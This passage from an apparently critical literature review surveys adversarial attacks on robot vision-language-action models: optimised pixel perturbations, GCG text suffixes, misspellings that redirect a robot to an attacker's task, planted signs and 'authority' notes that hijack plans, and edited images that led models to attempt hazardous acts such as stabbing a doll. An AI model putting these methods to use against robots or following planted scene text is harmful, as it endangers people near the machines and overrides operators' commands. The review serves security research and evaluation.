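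The full method has an average success rate of 76.2%. Most of the gain comes from using 20 varied instructions written by a language model. The rewordings add 2 to 11 percentage points. They help more when the initial instructions are a random sample, raising the attack's success rate on π0 from 25.4% to 54.2%. Success also depends heavily on the pixel limit. On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked at 1/255 but worked on over 95% of images at 8/255.

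These percentages come from single images in a dataset, not from full rollouts. *FreezeVLA* argues that freezing should last, because an arm that stays still keeps the camera's view the same, whereas a wrong movement changes the view and can make the perturbation useless. That is plausible for a static scene, but people and objects move in front of real cameras, and the paper does not measure how long a robot would stay frozen.

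*ADVLA* describes a norm-bounded attack in complete rollouts, again on OpenVLA in LIBERO. The attacker needs only the vision encoders and the projector, not the language model or the instruction. The attack makes the projected features of each image as different as possible from the genuine ones:

L = 1 − cos(F′, F).

Here F and F′ are the features of the genuine and the altered image, and the attacker increases L. The mean failure rate was 39% at a limit of 2/255 and 100% at 8/255. At 4/255 it was between 91% and 100%, depending on how long the optimisation ran. Random noise at the same limits gave a failure rate of 24% to 25%, barely above the 23.5% measured on unaltered images. One variant altered only the image patches with the most attention, fewer than 10% of the total, and still reached a failure rate of nearly 100% at 4/255.

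### Newer models under the same limits

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested three newer models. OpenVLA-OFT acts directly, DeepThinkVLA writes out its reasoning before acting, and RD-VLA repeats an internal computation without writing anything. The table gives success rates in LIBERO. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 51 brightness levels.

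| Model | Genuine image | Random noise | White-box attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Whether OpenVLA-OFT fails depends more on the pattern of an image change than on its size. The model coped with random changes typically several times larger than the attacker's limit, but failed in more than four out of five rollouts when the attacker chose the changes.

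Testing with only a weaker attack would have given the wrong ranking. When the attack followed the gradient for one step, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 83.5% of rollouts and DeepThinkVLA in 55.8%, but with ten steps DeepThinkVLA did better. Its written reasoning may not explain its robustness, since switching the reasoning off made no detectable difference under random noise.

### Why an invisible change needs the image stream

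A printed sticker could not reproduce any of these norm-bounded changes, because they are precise differences of a few brightness levels at particular pixels, and a small change in lighting or camera exposure would mask them. Trinh and colleagues therefore treat such tests as a worst-case measure of a model's sensitivity, not as a forecast of what a printed pattern would do.

The attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the model, for example in the camera's software or on the network that carries the images to a remote computer. The attack in *ADVLA* also requires computing a new change for every frame. One round of optimisation took about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so the six rounds needed for a 100% failure rate at 4/255 would take about 0.36 seconds. That is about twice as long as OpenVLA normally takes to produce an action, so this version of the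 attack would noticeably slow the robot.

Someone with that much access could also replace the camera image outright or, on some robots, tamper with the movement commands. The advantage of a subtle change is that a person watching the video feed would see nothing wrong. Using a finished patch requires no access to the robot's computers, but anyone can see the patch.

### How ordinary disturbances compare

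OpenVLA almost always fails when the camera is moved, so an attack that makes it fail every time is less remarkable than it sounds. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks using seven kinds of disturbance, none optimised by an attacker: changes to the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of the variants with a changed camera viewpoint and 15.6% of all variants.

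The camera may turn by as little as 2°, move to twice its usual distance, or travel 15° to 75° around the scene. A person would still recognise the scene, but a policy that has only seen it from one position gets an image unlike anything in its training data. OpenVLA also depends on that one camera. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a second camera on the wrist, succeeded in 56.4% of the camera variants, compared with 10.4% for a version without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. However, the wrist camera is also where Tae and Lee put their patch, so it can be used to attack the model.

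Models have improved a lot since then. The table combines results from Fei and colleagues with results from *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026). Cosmos Policy, Fast-WAM and ΔWAM are world action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions.

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
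| π0.5 (2025) | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| Fast-WAM (2026) | 16.4% | 44.5% | 78.2% | 51.5% |
| Leap-VLA (2026) | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 69.2% |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 60.4% | 67.9% | 96.2% | 80.5% |
| Cosmos Policy (2026) | 75.8% | 63.3% | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |

ΔWAM has the highest total, but its lead is doubtful. The plain average of its seven category scores is 83.4%, below the 86.5% for π0.5, and differences in category size seem unlikely to close that gap. Camera changes remain difficult for most of the newer models. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 with a different language model scores 80.0% over all variants, close to the figure in the table, but 65.7% under camera changes. Leap-VLA, by contrast, has the best camera score in the table but does poorly under lighting changes.

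Differences in fine-tuning can matter as much as differences between models. Fei and colleagues measured a 13.8% success rate for π0 under camera changes, while a later run of the same model, listed in *ΔWAM*, reached 61.0%.

Training on varied views helps most. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional simulated demonstrations with such disturbances, and success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The extra training data came from the same generator as the test, so it prepared the model for these particular disturbances, but success with a changed starting pose still rose only to 30.3%. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains the policy to act consistently on pairs of images that show the same moment from two cameras. Success under camera changes rose from 16.8% to 87.2%, and success at the usual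 viewpoint did not fall. Mixing in images from other cameras alone reached 74.7% under camera changes and lowered success at the usual viewpoint from 91.1% to 78.7%.

Robustness to ordinary disturbances does not carry over to attacks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 75.8% of the LIBERO-Plus variants with image noise, but its success rate was only 18.2% in Trinh and colleagues' test, where a white-box attack changed the image by at most eight brightness levels. π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of all LIBERO-Plus variants, but a patch on the gripper made it fail nearly every task it could otherwise solve.

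## What do altered instructions do, alone and together with altered images?

A VLA model processes its instruction again at every control step or before each new action chunk, so an attacker who alters the text once, before the robot starts, influences the whole rollout without touching the camera or the scene. The attacker could alter the text in the app that relays the user's command or in the speech-to-text software.

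Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. A pixel's brightness can go from 120 to 121, but no word lies just beyond "bowl". White-box text attacks get around this with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers first used to make chatbots ignore their safety training. Every token enters the model as a vector e. The software computes the gradient g of the attacker's loss with respect to that vector, then estimates how the loss would change if another token, with vector e′, took its place:

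ΔL ≈ g · (e′ − e).

Suppose the current token has embedding e = (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss at that point is g = (0.5, −0.2). Switching to a token at (0, 1) would change the loss by an estimated −0.7, and switching to one at (1, 1) by −0.2, so an attacker who wants a low loss would prefer the first. The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and a new word is a large one, so the software runs the model on the most promising candidates, keeps the best and repeats the process.

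In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) used GCG to optimise a short suffix added to OpenVLA's instructions. According to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), the suffixes made the model output low-level actions the attacker chose. A suffix added at the start also kept its effect over many steps as the camera image changed. Yan and colleagues add that suffixes built on one model could work on others.

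Repeating an action is much easier than completing a task. To put a bowl on a plate, the arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, and each step needs a different movement. A suffix that forces the same movement throughout can stop the robot from completing the user's task, but it can't make the robot complete a different one.

### Harmless text can do as much damage

Some models fail when an instruction is worded unusually, even if no attacker chose the words. Fei and colleagues rewrote LIBERO instructions in richer or more complex language, and success in simulation fell from 76.5% to 26.8% for OpenVLA, from 94.2% to 61.0% for π0 and from 97.1% to 81.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Newer models have barely improved on OpenVLA-OFT's result. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the best of seven published models succeeded in 81.8% of the reworded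 tasks, against 79.5% for OpenVLA-OFT.

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared hostile and harmless additions on the same models. The table gives the models' success rates in LIBERO before any robustness training, calculated from the retrained models' reported scores and gains.

| Change to the instruction | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.25% | 96.50% | 89.75% |
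| Hostile command at the end | 36.00% | 1.75% | 68.75% |
| Gibberish at the end | 25.75% | 93.00% | 39.00% |
| Remark about an irrelevant object | 17.50% | 2.25% | 3.00% |
| The request repeated in other words | 62.50% | 95.00% | 72.00% |

A remark about an irrelevant object hurt OpenVLA and π0 more than a hostile command did, and hurt OpenVLA-OFT about as much. A high failure rate after a text attack is therefore weak evidence that the attacker's choice of words mattered. A fair test needs a harmless text change of similar length as a control, just as a test of a patch needs a random-noise patch.

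Simulation results also predicted performance on real hardware poorly. Gibberish in the instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO. On an AIRBOT arm, adding gibberish to the end of the instruction cut the model's successes from 8 to 1 in 10 trials on one task and from 10 to 0 on another.

*FlowHijack* (2026), by contrast, reports two small probes in which π0 still performed the task after the researchers added related words to the instruction or deleted a noun. They concluded that the model relies mostly on vision and would probably ignore an attack through the text. Two probes can't support such a general conclusion, and the table shows that π0's reaction depends heavily on what the added text contains.

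### SABER: an attacker that learns from rollouts

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit instructions without access to the target model's internals. The attacker can change characters, replace words or insert a clause, using up to four tool calls and changing up to 200 characters. The simulator then runs the target with both the original and the edited instruction. If the target succeeds with the original and fails with the edited version, the attacker receives a reward of 1, minus a penalty for long edits and many tool calls.

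The researchers trained this attacker against π0.5 on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite, then tested it on the other three against π0.5 and five other models. The table gives average success rates for the six models in simulation.

| Suite | Original instruction | Edited instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% |
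| Mean | 93.9% | 73.3% |

The attack was by far the most effective on LIBERO-Goal. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Goal and Long requiring more planning. The scene shortcut is a better explanation, because it is of little use on Goal. On Object, where the shortcut works well, the edits made no difference to π0.5 or GR00T-N1.5.

Each model ran only 15 rollouts per suite, so one extra failure lowers its score by 6.7 percentage points. The drop on Goal is well supported, since total successes fell from 90 in 90 rollouts to 46, but most individual drops on Spatial and Object are only one to three rollouts.

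The size of the edits is less clear. The average for this objective is 13 characters in one of the paper's tables and 76 in the table comparing training methods. An instruction such as "Put the bowl on the plate" has only 25 characters. Even a 13-character edit can change which object the instruction refers to, and the reward doesn't check that the meaning stays the same. Some of the failures may therefore be cases where the robot correctly followed the edited instruction.

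Training added little to the attack's strength. In a direct comparison, SABER lowered success by 16.7 percentage points, and an untrained attacker, GPT-5 mini with the same tools, lowered it by 14.5. The main benefit of training was smaller edits, with 76 characters changed instead of 169. Wu and colleagues did not test random edits of the same length, so it is also unclear whether chosen edits lower success more than random ones would.

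Two other versions of SABER aimed to lengthen rollouts and to increase violations of physical limits, such as collisions and excessive force. Steps rose by 55% and violations by 33%. Failed tasks probably explain part of the increase in steps, because a robot that doesn't finish keeps moving until time runs out. The increase in violations is hard to interpret because ordinary rollouts already averaged more than three per step.

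### Redirecting the robot to another goal

SABER's main objective is to make the robot fail. Puthumanaillam and colleagues set the harder goal of making the robot carry out a different task, chosen in advance, while the instruction still reads as the original. For example, a slight misspelling of "stove" makes the robot put the bowl on the plate instead of the stove. The altered text must not mention the plate or contain any phrase that overrides the command. An attack succeeds only if the rollout ends with the attacker's goal achieved and the user's goal unmet. This is a grounding attack in the strict sense, because the robot performs a sensible task with the wrong place as its target.

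The search uses the model as its own guide. For each image, the software computes the movement for the original instruction, A_b, for an open request for the attacker's task, A_t, and for the altered instruction, A. It then measures how close A is to each of the other two:

d_t = ‖A − A_t‖² / ‖A_b − A_t‖²

d_b = ‖A − A_b‖² / ‖A_b − A_t‖².

Suppose that reaching the stove, which is to the right, requires a shift of +0.4 and reaching the plate requires −0.2. One misspelling produces +0.3, which gives d_t = 0.25/0.36 = 0.69 and d_b = 0.01/0.36 = 0.03, so the arm still goes to the stove. (The full version adds a small constant to the denominator.) Another misspelling produces −0.1, which reverses the two values, so the search ranks it higher.

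An altered instruction must score well on more than one image, because the robot's first wrong movement changes every later image. The software therefore runs full rollouts with the best candidate instructions, adds the resulting images to its collection, and scores new candidates on the whole collection. The attacker needs no gradients but must be able to try many instructions on the same model in the same scene.

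The researchers tested nine models in LIBERO and kept only the cases in which the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked openly. In those cases, the attack's success rate ranged from 82.8% for VLA-0, which writes its actions as ordinary text, to 97.5% for π0.5, and it was over 90% for seven of the nine models. Successful edits changed 3.4 characters on average.

These percentages measure how often the search finds a text that works from one exact starting state. The final check is a single rollout from that state, with the same random seed for models that generate actions from noise. The simulation doesn't show whether the same misspelling would work if the bowl were two centimetres to the left.

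The success rates for open requests are also hard to reconcile with earlier studies. When asked directly, OpenVLA-OFT reportedly completed 97.2% of the alternative tasks on LIBERO-Object, and π0.5 completed 96.8%. With swapped instructions on the same suite, Xie and Alanwar found success rates of 0% to 1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 28% for π0.5. Fei and colleagues also found success close to zero when they named a different object. The choice of tasks might explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. If the earlier studies are right, most of these cases should never have passed the filter. The LIBERO-Goal results are more credible because both models followed alternative instructions there in the earlier studies too. On that suite, the attack succeeded in 94.2% of cases for OpenVLA-OFT and 97.9% for π0.5.

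On Goal, the attack may work because a misspelled destination word makes the model default to one of the familiar tasks in the scene, and a search over many misspellings can find one that leads to the attacker's task. In π0.5, Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the internal values at the misspelled destination word with those from the correct spelling, and the first movement no longer resembled the attacker's task. Doing the same for words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect. Correcting the spelling before the text reached the model cut the attack's success from 95.1% to 31.8%, which also fits this explanation.

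The researchers also ran the search on a real SO-100 arm with π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1, after fine-tuning each on 20 tabletop tasks. They report that success on the original tasks collapsed under the altered instructions. Each condition had 15 trials. Between trials, a person moved the objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to 15°, so these trials are a better test than the simulation of whether one altered instruction works from several starting positions.

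### Four edits that change the meaning

Yan and colleagues tested edits that change what an instruction refers to but keep it fluent. Their attack suite, VLA-Fool, uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to find the most influential word, then limits replacements to one type of change and to the same part of speech as the original word. The table gives failure rates for OpenVLA in simulation. The last row, the baseline without an attack, comes from the OpenVLA paper because VLA-Fool's results include no such rollouts.

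| Edit | Example | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reference | "the one" for "the black bowl" | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 74.1% |
| Changed attribute | "the drawer" for "the top drawer" | 33.3% | 83.3% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Blurred scope | "near" for "between" | 40.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| Negation or comparison | "not the largest" for "the largest" | 36.7% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 52.3% |
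| No attack | – | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |

When "the one" replaced "the black bowl" in the instruction, the arm moved toward the correct drawer but grasped the wrong object or moved unsteadily. Without the word "top", the robot failed to open the correct drawer. When the instruction gave a blurred description of a bowl on a stove, the gripper stopped above the stove and closed without grasping anything. When the instruction used a negative phrase to describe the middle drawer, the arm moved at random.

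Not all of these failures are grounding errors. An instruction to open "the drawer" of a cabinet with three drawers doesn't specify which one, and a robot that correctly follows an instruction to avoid the largest object will fail a task that requires it. Yan and colleagues found that failures became more common as the edited sentence grew less similar in meaning to the original, but a model that understood every word would show the same pattern.

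On LIBERO-Long, blurred scope and changed attributes raised the failure rate by only 4 and 8 percentage points over the published baseline. That baseline may not apply, because Yan and colleagues give a limit of 200 steps per rollout, while the six models in the SABER study needed an average of 355 steps for Long tasks without an attack. Many rollouts would run out of time under a 200-step limit. Half of them succeeded after a blurred-scope edit, so the limit may have been different for that suite, but only a run without an attack could settle this.

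The sample is also small, with five trials on each of ten tasks, or 50 rollouts per suite. Every failure rate should therefore be a multiple of 2%, but many are not. For example, 54.17% is 13 out of 24, and 40.48% is 17 out of 42. With 42 rollouts, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 56%. The means for blurred scope and negation also don't match their rows, which average 42.6% and 50.9%. Elsewhere, the paper reports failure rates above 60% for all categories, although three of the four edits average less than that.

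Optimisation seems to have contributed little. Ordinary GCG, which was free to choose any token, reached a mean failure rate of 79.2%, but adding random code-like text reached 82.3% without access to the model. Fei and colleagues' harmless rewordings made OpenVLA fail in 73.2% of rollouts, about as often as the strongest of the four edits. This comparison is rough because the rewordings often changed more of the sentence than the edits did.

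### Changing the image and the instruction together

VLA-Fool's joint attack alters both inputs to maximise a misalignment loss, the average change in cosine similarity over all pairs of image patches and words:

L = (1/NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ′)|.

Here pᵢ is the vector for image patch i, wⱼ is the vector for word j, and the primes mark the altered versions. N is the number of patches and M is the number of words.

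In a hypothetical example, an image has only two patches, one showing a bowl and the other a plate, and the instruction has only the words "bowl" and "plate". The table gives invented similarities before and after two attacks.

| Pair | Original | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl patch, "bowl" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bowl patch, "plate" | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Plate patch, "bowl" | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
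| Plate patch, "plate" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Attack 1 changes the similarities by 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so L = 1.6/4 = 0.4. Attack 2 lowers each by 0.4, so L is again 0.4. But the word "bowl" matches the plate best after Attack 1 and still matches the bowl best after Attack 2. The loss measures how much the similarities change but doesn't measure whether the words match the wrong objects. It also uses vectors from the separate image and text encoders, before fusion, while OpenVLA connects words to objects largely in the layers after fusion.

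The paper describes a second loss term for the deviation in the robot's movement, but the formula doesn't include it. Yan and colleagues later state that the attack ignores movement and only maximises the misalignment.

The mean failure rates were 95.6% to 100%, again for OpenVLA in simulation:

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | – | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 97.6% |
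| Object | 100% | – | 96.7% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 100% | – | 100% | 96.7% |
| Long | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |

For every other attack, the paper reports one result per suite. Here it reports results for pairs of suites and leaves the diagonal, where a suite would be paired with itself, blank. Neither the text nor the caption explains why, even in the December 2025 revision. The researchers may have combined instructions from one suite with scenes from another. The robot might then be told to pick up orange juice in a scene that contains none. It would almost always fail without any optimised change, and the table would mostly measure the effect of mismatched tasks. Alternatively, the attacker may have optimised the changes on one suite and tested them on another, which would be a much more impressive result.

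A simple control, running the same pairs of suites with unmodified images and instructions, would distinguish the two. Hou and colleagues' results with contradictory instructions suggest what it might show. Even without any optimisation, OpenVLA completed the original task in only 22.5% of those rollouts.

### Is broken alignment "sufficient and necessary" for failure?

Yan and colleagues conclude from these failure rates that breaking the match between image and text is both "sufficient and necessary" to make the robot fail. That would mean the robot always fails when the match is broken and never fails while it is intact.

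The paper's results contradict the claim that a large disturbance to the match between image and text always causes failure. Some rollouts succeeded even after the attack had maximised the loss. The authors call this residual robustness and attribute it to altered inputs that still resembled the intended task. The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that a large disturbance usually causes failure. But the attack also changes the image and the text in other ways, so the failures may not come from the lost match. Zhang and colleagues' masking experiments also showed that π0.5 can usually reach objects in familiar positions without that match.

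The experiment provides no evidence that a broken match is necessary for failure, because it only covers cases in which the attacker disturbed the match. To support that claim, researchers would have to measure the match in failures with other causes and find it broken every time. That is unlikely, because a clumsy grasp or a patch that only disturbs the movement can also make a task fail.

### What would show that a joint attack adds something?

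A robot that often fails under a joint attack could be failing because of the altered image or the altered instruction alone, so a high failure rate doesn't show that the combination matters. In VLA-Fool, a patch on the robot's arm caused failure in 100% of rollouts on all four suites with the instruction unchanged, so no joint attack could produce a higher failure rate.

A proper test of whether the changes reinforce each other would run the same tasks under four conditions: no change (success rate s₀), only the altered text (s_T), only the altered image (s_I), and both (s_TI). If the two changes act independently, each preserves the same share of successes with or without the other, so the expected value of s_TI is s_T · s_I / s₀. A lower s_TI means that the changes reinforce each other. Fei and colleagues use the same four rates to define a "compositionality gap", which is negative exactly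 when s_TI is below this expected value.

Xie and colleagues report success rates with gibberish added to the end of the instruction, with random blocks covering parts of the image, with both changes, and with neither. Neither change was optimised, so this tests corruption rather than an attack. The success rates again come from LIBERO and were measured before the models had robustness training.

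| Model | No change | Text only | Image only | Expected with both | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.25% | 25.75% | 35.75% | 13.1% | 6.00% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.50% | 93.00% | 94.50% | 91.1% | 93.50% |
| π0 | 89.75% | 39.00% | 87.25% | 37.9% | 39.75% |

When both the instruction and the image were altered, only OpenVLA did clearly worse than it would have if the two effects were independent. For π0, the gibberish instructions caused nearly all the harm, and covering parts of the image as well made no visible difference. Yan and colleagues tested their joint attack only on OpenVLA, so their results might not carry over to the other models.

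An attacker might care about standards other than independence. The halves of a joint attack may be weak by themselves because the software optimised them to work together. A fair comparison therefore also needs the best text-only and image-only attacks, with the same limits on the changes and the same computing time. The limits should be tight enough that neither of these attacks causes 100% failure alone.

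*JECA^2* (2026) includes part of this comparison for a vision-language model that detects manipulated images rather than controlling a robot. The attack succeeded in 80.3% of cases through the image alone, 73.5% through the text representation alone and 87.2% through both, a gain of 6.9 percentage points over the image alone. If the two attacks had succeeded independently, the combined rate would have been 1 − 0.197 × 0.265, or 94.8%, so they must often have succeeded on the same images.

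Some attacks target the match between image and text but alter only one input. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes one of these, UPA-RFAS, which optimises a patch to disrupt that match, attract the model's attention and change the predicted movement. Comparing patches optimised with and without the aim of disrupting the match would show whether that aim helps the attack even when the instruction stays the same.

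Researchers should also record where the gripper first closes, as Zhang and colleagues did for moved objects. A joint attack might cause no more failures than a patch alone but send the arm to the wrong object more often.

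## Can something placed in the scene change the task the robot carries out?

Someone who can't alter a robot's instructions or its camera feed may still be able to tape a sheet of paper to a wall in front of it. A written sign can make the robot switch to another task or mistake one object for another, even though the operator's instruction hasn't changed and the robot otherwise works normally. By contrast, the printed patch that Wang and colleagues tested on a real arm only made it move erratically.

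Most of the evidence comes from general vision-language models such as GPT-4o, which answer in words. On a robot, such a model writes a plan or picks a command from a list, and separate control software produces the movements. A VLA model outputs the movements itself, so results from one type of model may not apply to the other.

### Why a sign can act as a command

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a vision-language model as

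y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

Here f_v turns the image I into vectors, f_t turns the operator's prompt p into vectors in the same space, and the language model f_l processes both together and outputs the text y. Words on a sign enter through f_v and the operator's words through f_t, but inside f_l both are vectors that can influence the answer. The formula gives neither priority, so any difference in how the model treats them is learned in training.

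Ignoring all writing would not be a good rule either, because a car has to obey a stop sign and a robot may have to read the label on a medicine bottle. Burbano and colleagues mention road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs, which autonomous cars already struggle to interpret. Whether to follow a sign depends on who put it there and whether it fits the situation, and a robot often can't tell either from the image.

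Security researchers use the term prompt injection for instructions planted in material that a model is only supposed to process. Writing in the scene can also act as a false label, which contains no instruction but causes the model to misidentify an object.

### CHAI: signs for drones and cars

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". The attacker can't see inside the target model, but knows its task and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and can observe its answers. A second language model proposes short phrases, the software pastes each one into a set of images, and the target's answers show which phrases work. A search then varies the phrase and the colours together to produce one sign meant to work in many views of a scene.

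The table shows how often two models made the decision the attacker wanted, on images the search had not used. InternVL2.5 is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for an emergency landing (simulation) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a police car from a drone (simulation) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
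| Choose a driving action (recorded street scenes) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 often made the attacker's choice even when there was no sign in the scene. If the sign never corrected such a mistake, it changed only about 27% of the driving decisions that the model would otherwise have got right, compared with about 82% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o made the attacker's choice in 81.8% of the driving cases and 72.75% of the landings on the images used to design the signs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for the landings, which is not in the current version of the paper. A sign designed for one view worked better in that view (84.4%), but its success rate fell to 48.4% on new images.

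The driving agent, DriveLM, prompts the model with a series of questions about the road before it chooses an action. In one example, the model first chose to brake because pedestrians were crossing, but with a sign in view it chose to turn left and cited the traffic signals in its explanation. The police-car sign was a false label that only put the police department's name on a civilian car.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in closed loop, where the simulated drone kept flying and took new images after each decision. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the roof with debris had a sign saying it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. These runs all used one pair of roofs and the same flight path, whereas the 72.75% figure covers a more varied set of images, so the higher rate does not show that attacks grow stronger in closed loop.

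In a test on real hardware, the researchers parked a second vehicle in front of a small robot car, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the parked vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These percentages count decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a crash, then cited the sign as a reason to think driving on was safe. Better object recognition alone would therefore not have prevented the error.

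In the car experiment's runs without a sign, the researchers also removed the objects that carried the signs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of a sheet of paper. The landing experiment gives some evidence that the words matter, because a sign with optimised colours but an unsuitable phrase diverted GPT-4o in only 6.3% of images.

### Twenty notes on a sorting table

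*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control. The researchers photographed a table at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that held plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note below the baskets. Fruit belonged in the blue basket. A vision-language model had to name the item to pick up, the basket to put it in and the steps in between. No robot carried out the plans.

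They wrote 20 notes in four categories:

- **Generic signs** labelled a place, for example as a collection point.
- **Task redefinitions** stated a different sorting rule.
- **Authority notes** posed as a message from the system, the operator or a safety procedure.
- **Conflict notes** contradicted the operator's command.

A neutral note wishing the reader a nice day served as the control. There were 5,670 trials in total, across three arrangements of the baskets and objects, three wordings of the command, three models and ten repetitions. The table shows the share of trials in which the model's plan matched the attacker's aim, averaged over the three wordings.

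| Note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic sign | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task redefinition | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Conflict | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The control rules out the mere presence of paper as the cause. The zeros for generic signs offer limited reassurance because none of those signs named a basket by colour. Even if the model had treated their text as true, its plan would probably have stayed the same. In the CHAI landing task, a sign that only described a roof was enough to change the decision because the description was directly relevant to it.

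Redefining the task worked only when the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule. The attack success rate was then 20% for GPT-4o, 38% for Gemini and 6% for Qwen, compared with 0% when the command just named the fruit or the basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite. Writing fuller instructions to prevent mistakes could therefore make this kind of attack easier.

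Results also differed between models within a category. One note that told the robot to move the carrot instead worked every time on Gemini with two of the three commands, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen. The trials are less varied than their number implies, because the researchers set the models to minimise randomness, which made the ten repetitions close to copies. Each model faced only 180 distinct combinations of note, command and layout. By August 2026, all three models were well behind the newest ones.

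In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. The explanations show that the models had read the text, but they are weaker evidence of why a model chose a basket, because the required answer format put the explanation after the item, the basket and the steps.

Qwen usually rejected the note when its explanation mentioned it. It explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the 1,710 failed attacks on it, or about 345 trials, and complied in 90. It therefore followed about a fifth of the notes it mentioned, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. These counts conflict with the paper's statement that Qwen complied whenever its explanation mentioned the note, and they weaken the paper's view that Qwen resisted through inattention. Still, Qwen didn't mention the note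 in most of the failed attacks, so a more conspicuous note might work better on it.

Text in the scene can cause trouble without changing the task. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) searches for text that slows the robot down by making the model reason for too long.

### The doll that looks like an apple

An attacker can also change what the objects look like without changing any text. Robocurve, an American company that evaluates robot safety, published a test of this kind called RoboSpoof in November 2026, under the title *You Can't See Everything*. According to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), the company tested two general models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all at their highest reasoning settings. Each model controlled two real robot arms and received images from three low-resolution cameras.

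The five tasks were to stab a baby doll, put a power strip in water, pour water into a toaster, mix two dangerous chemicals and pour out a drink that was really bleach. The models received the true images, images blurred as if by a dirty lens, or images edited by AI to hide the hazard. In the edited images, the doll became an apple, the toaster a pot and the chemicals ordinary drinks. With 12 repetitions for every model and task, each condition had 300 trials. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the number of attempts:

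| Camera images | Attempts at the hazardous task (real arms) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Edited | 291 of 300 | 97% |

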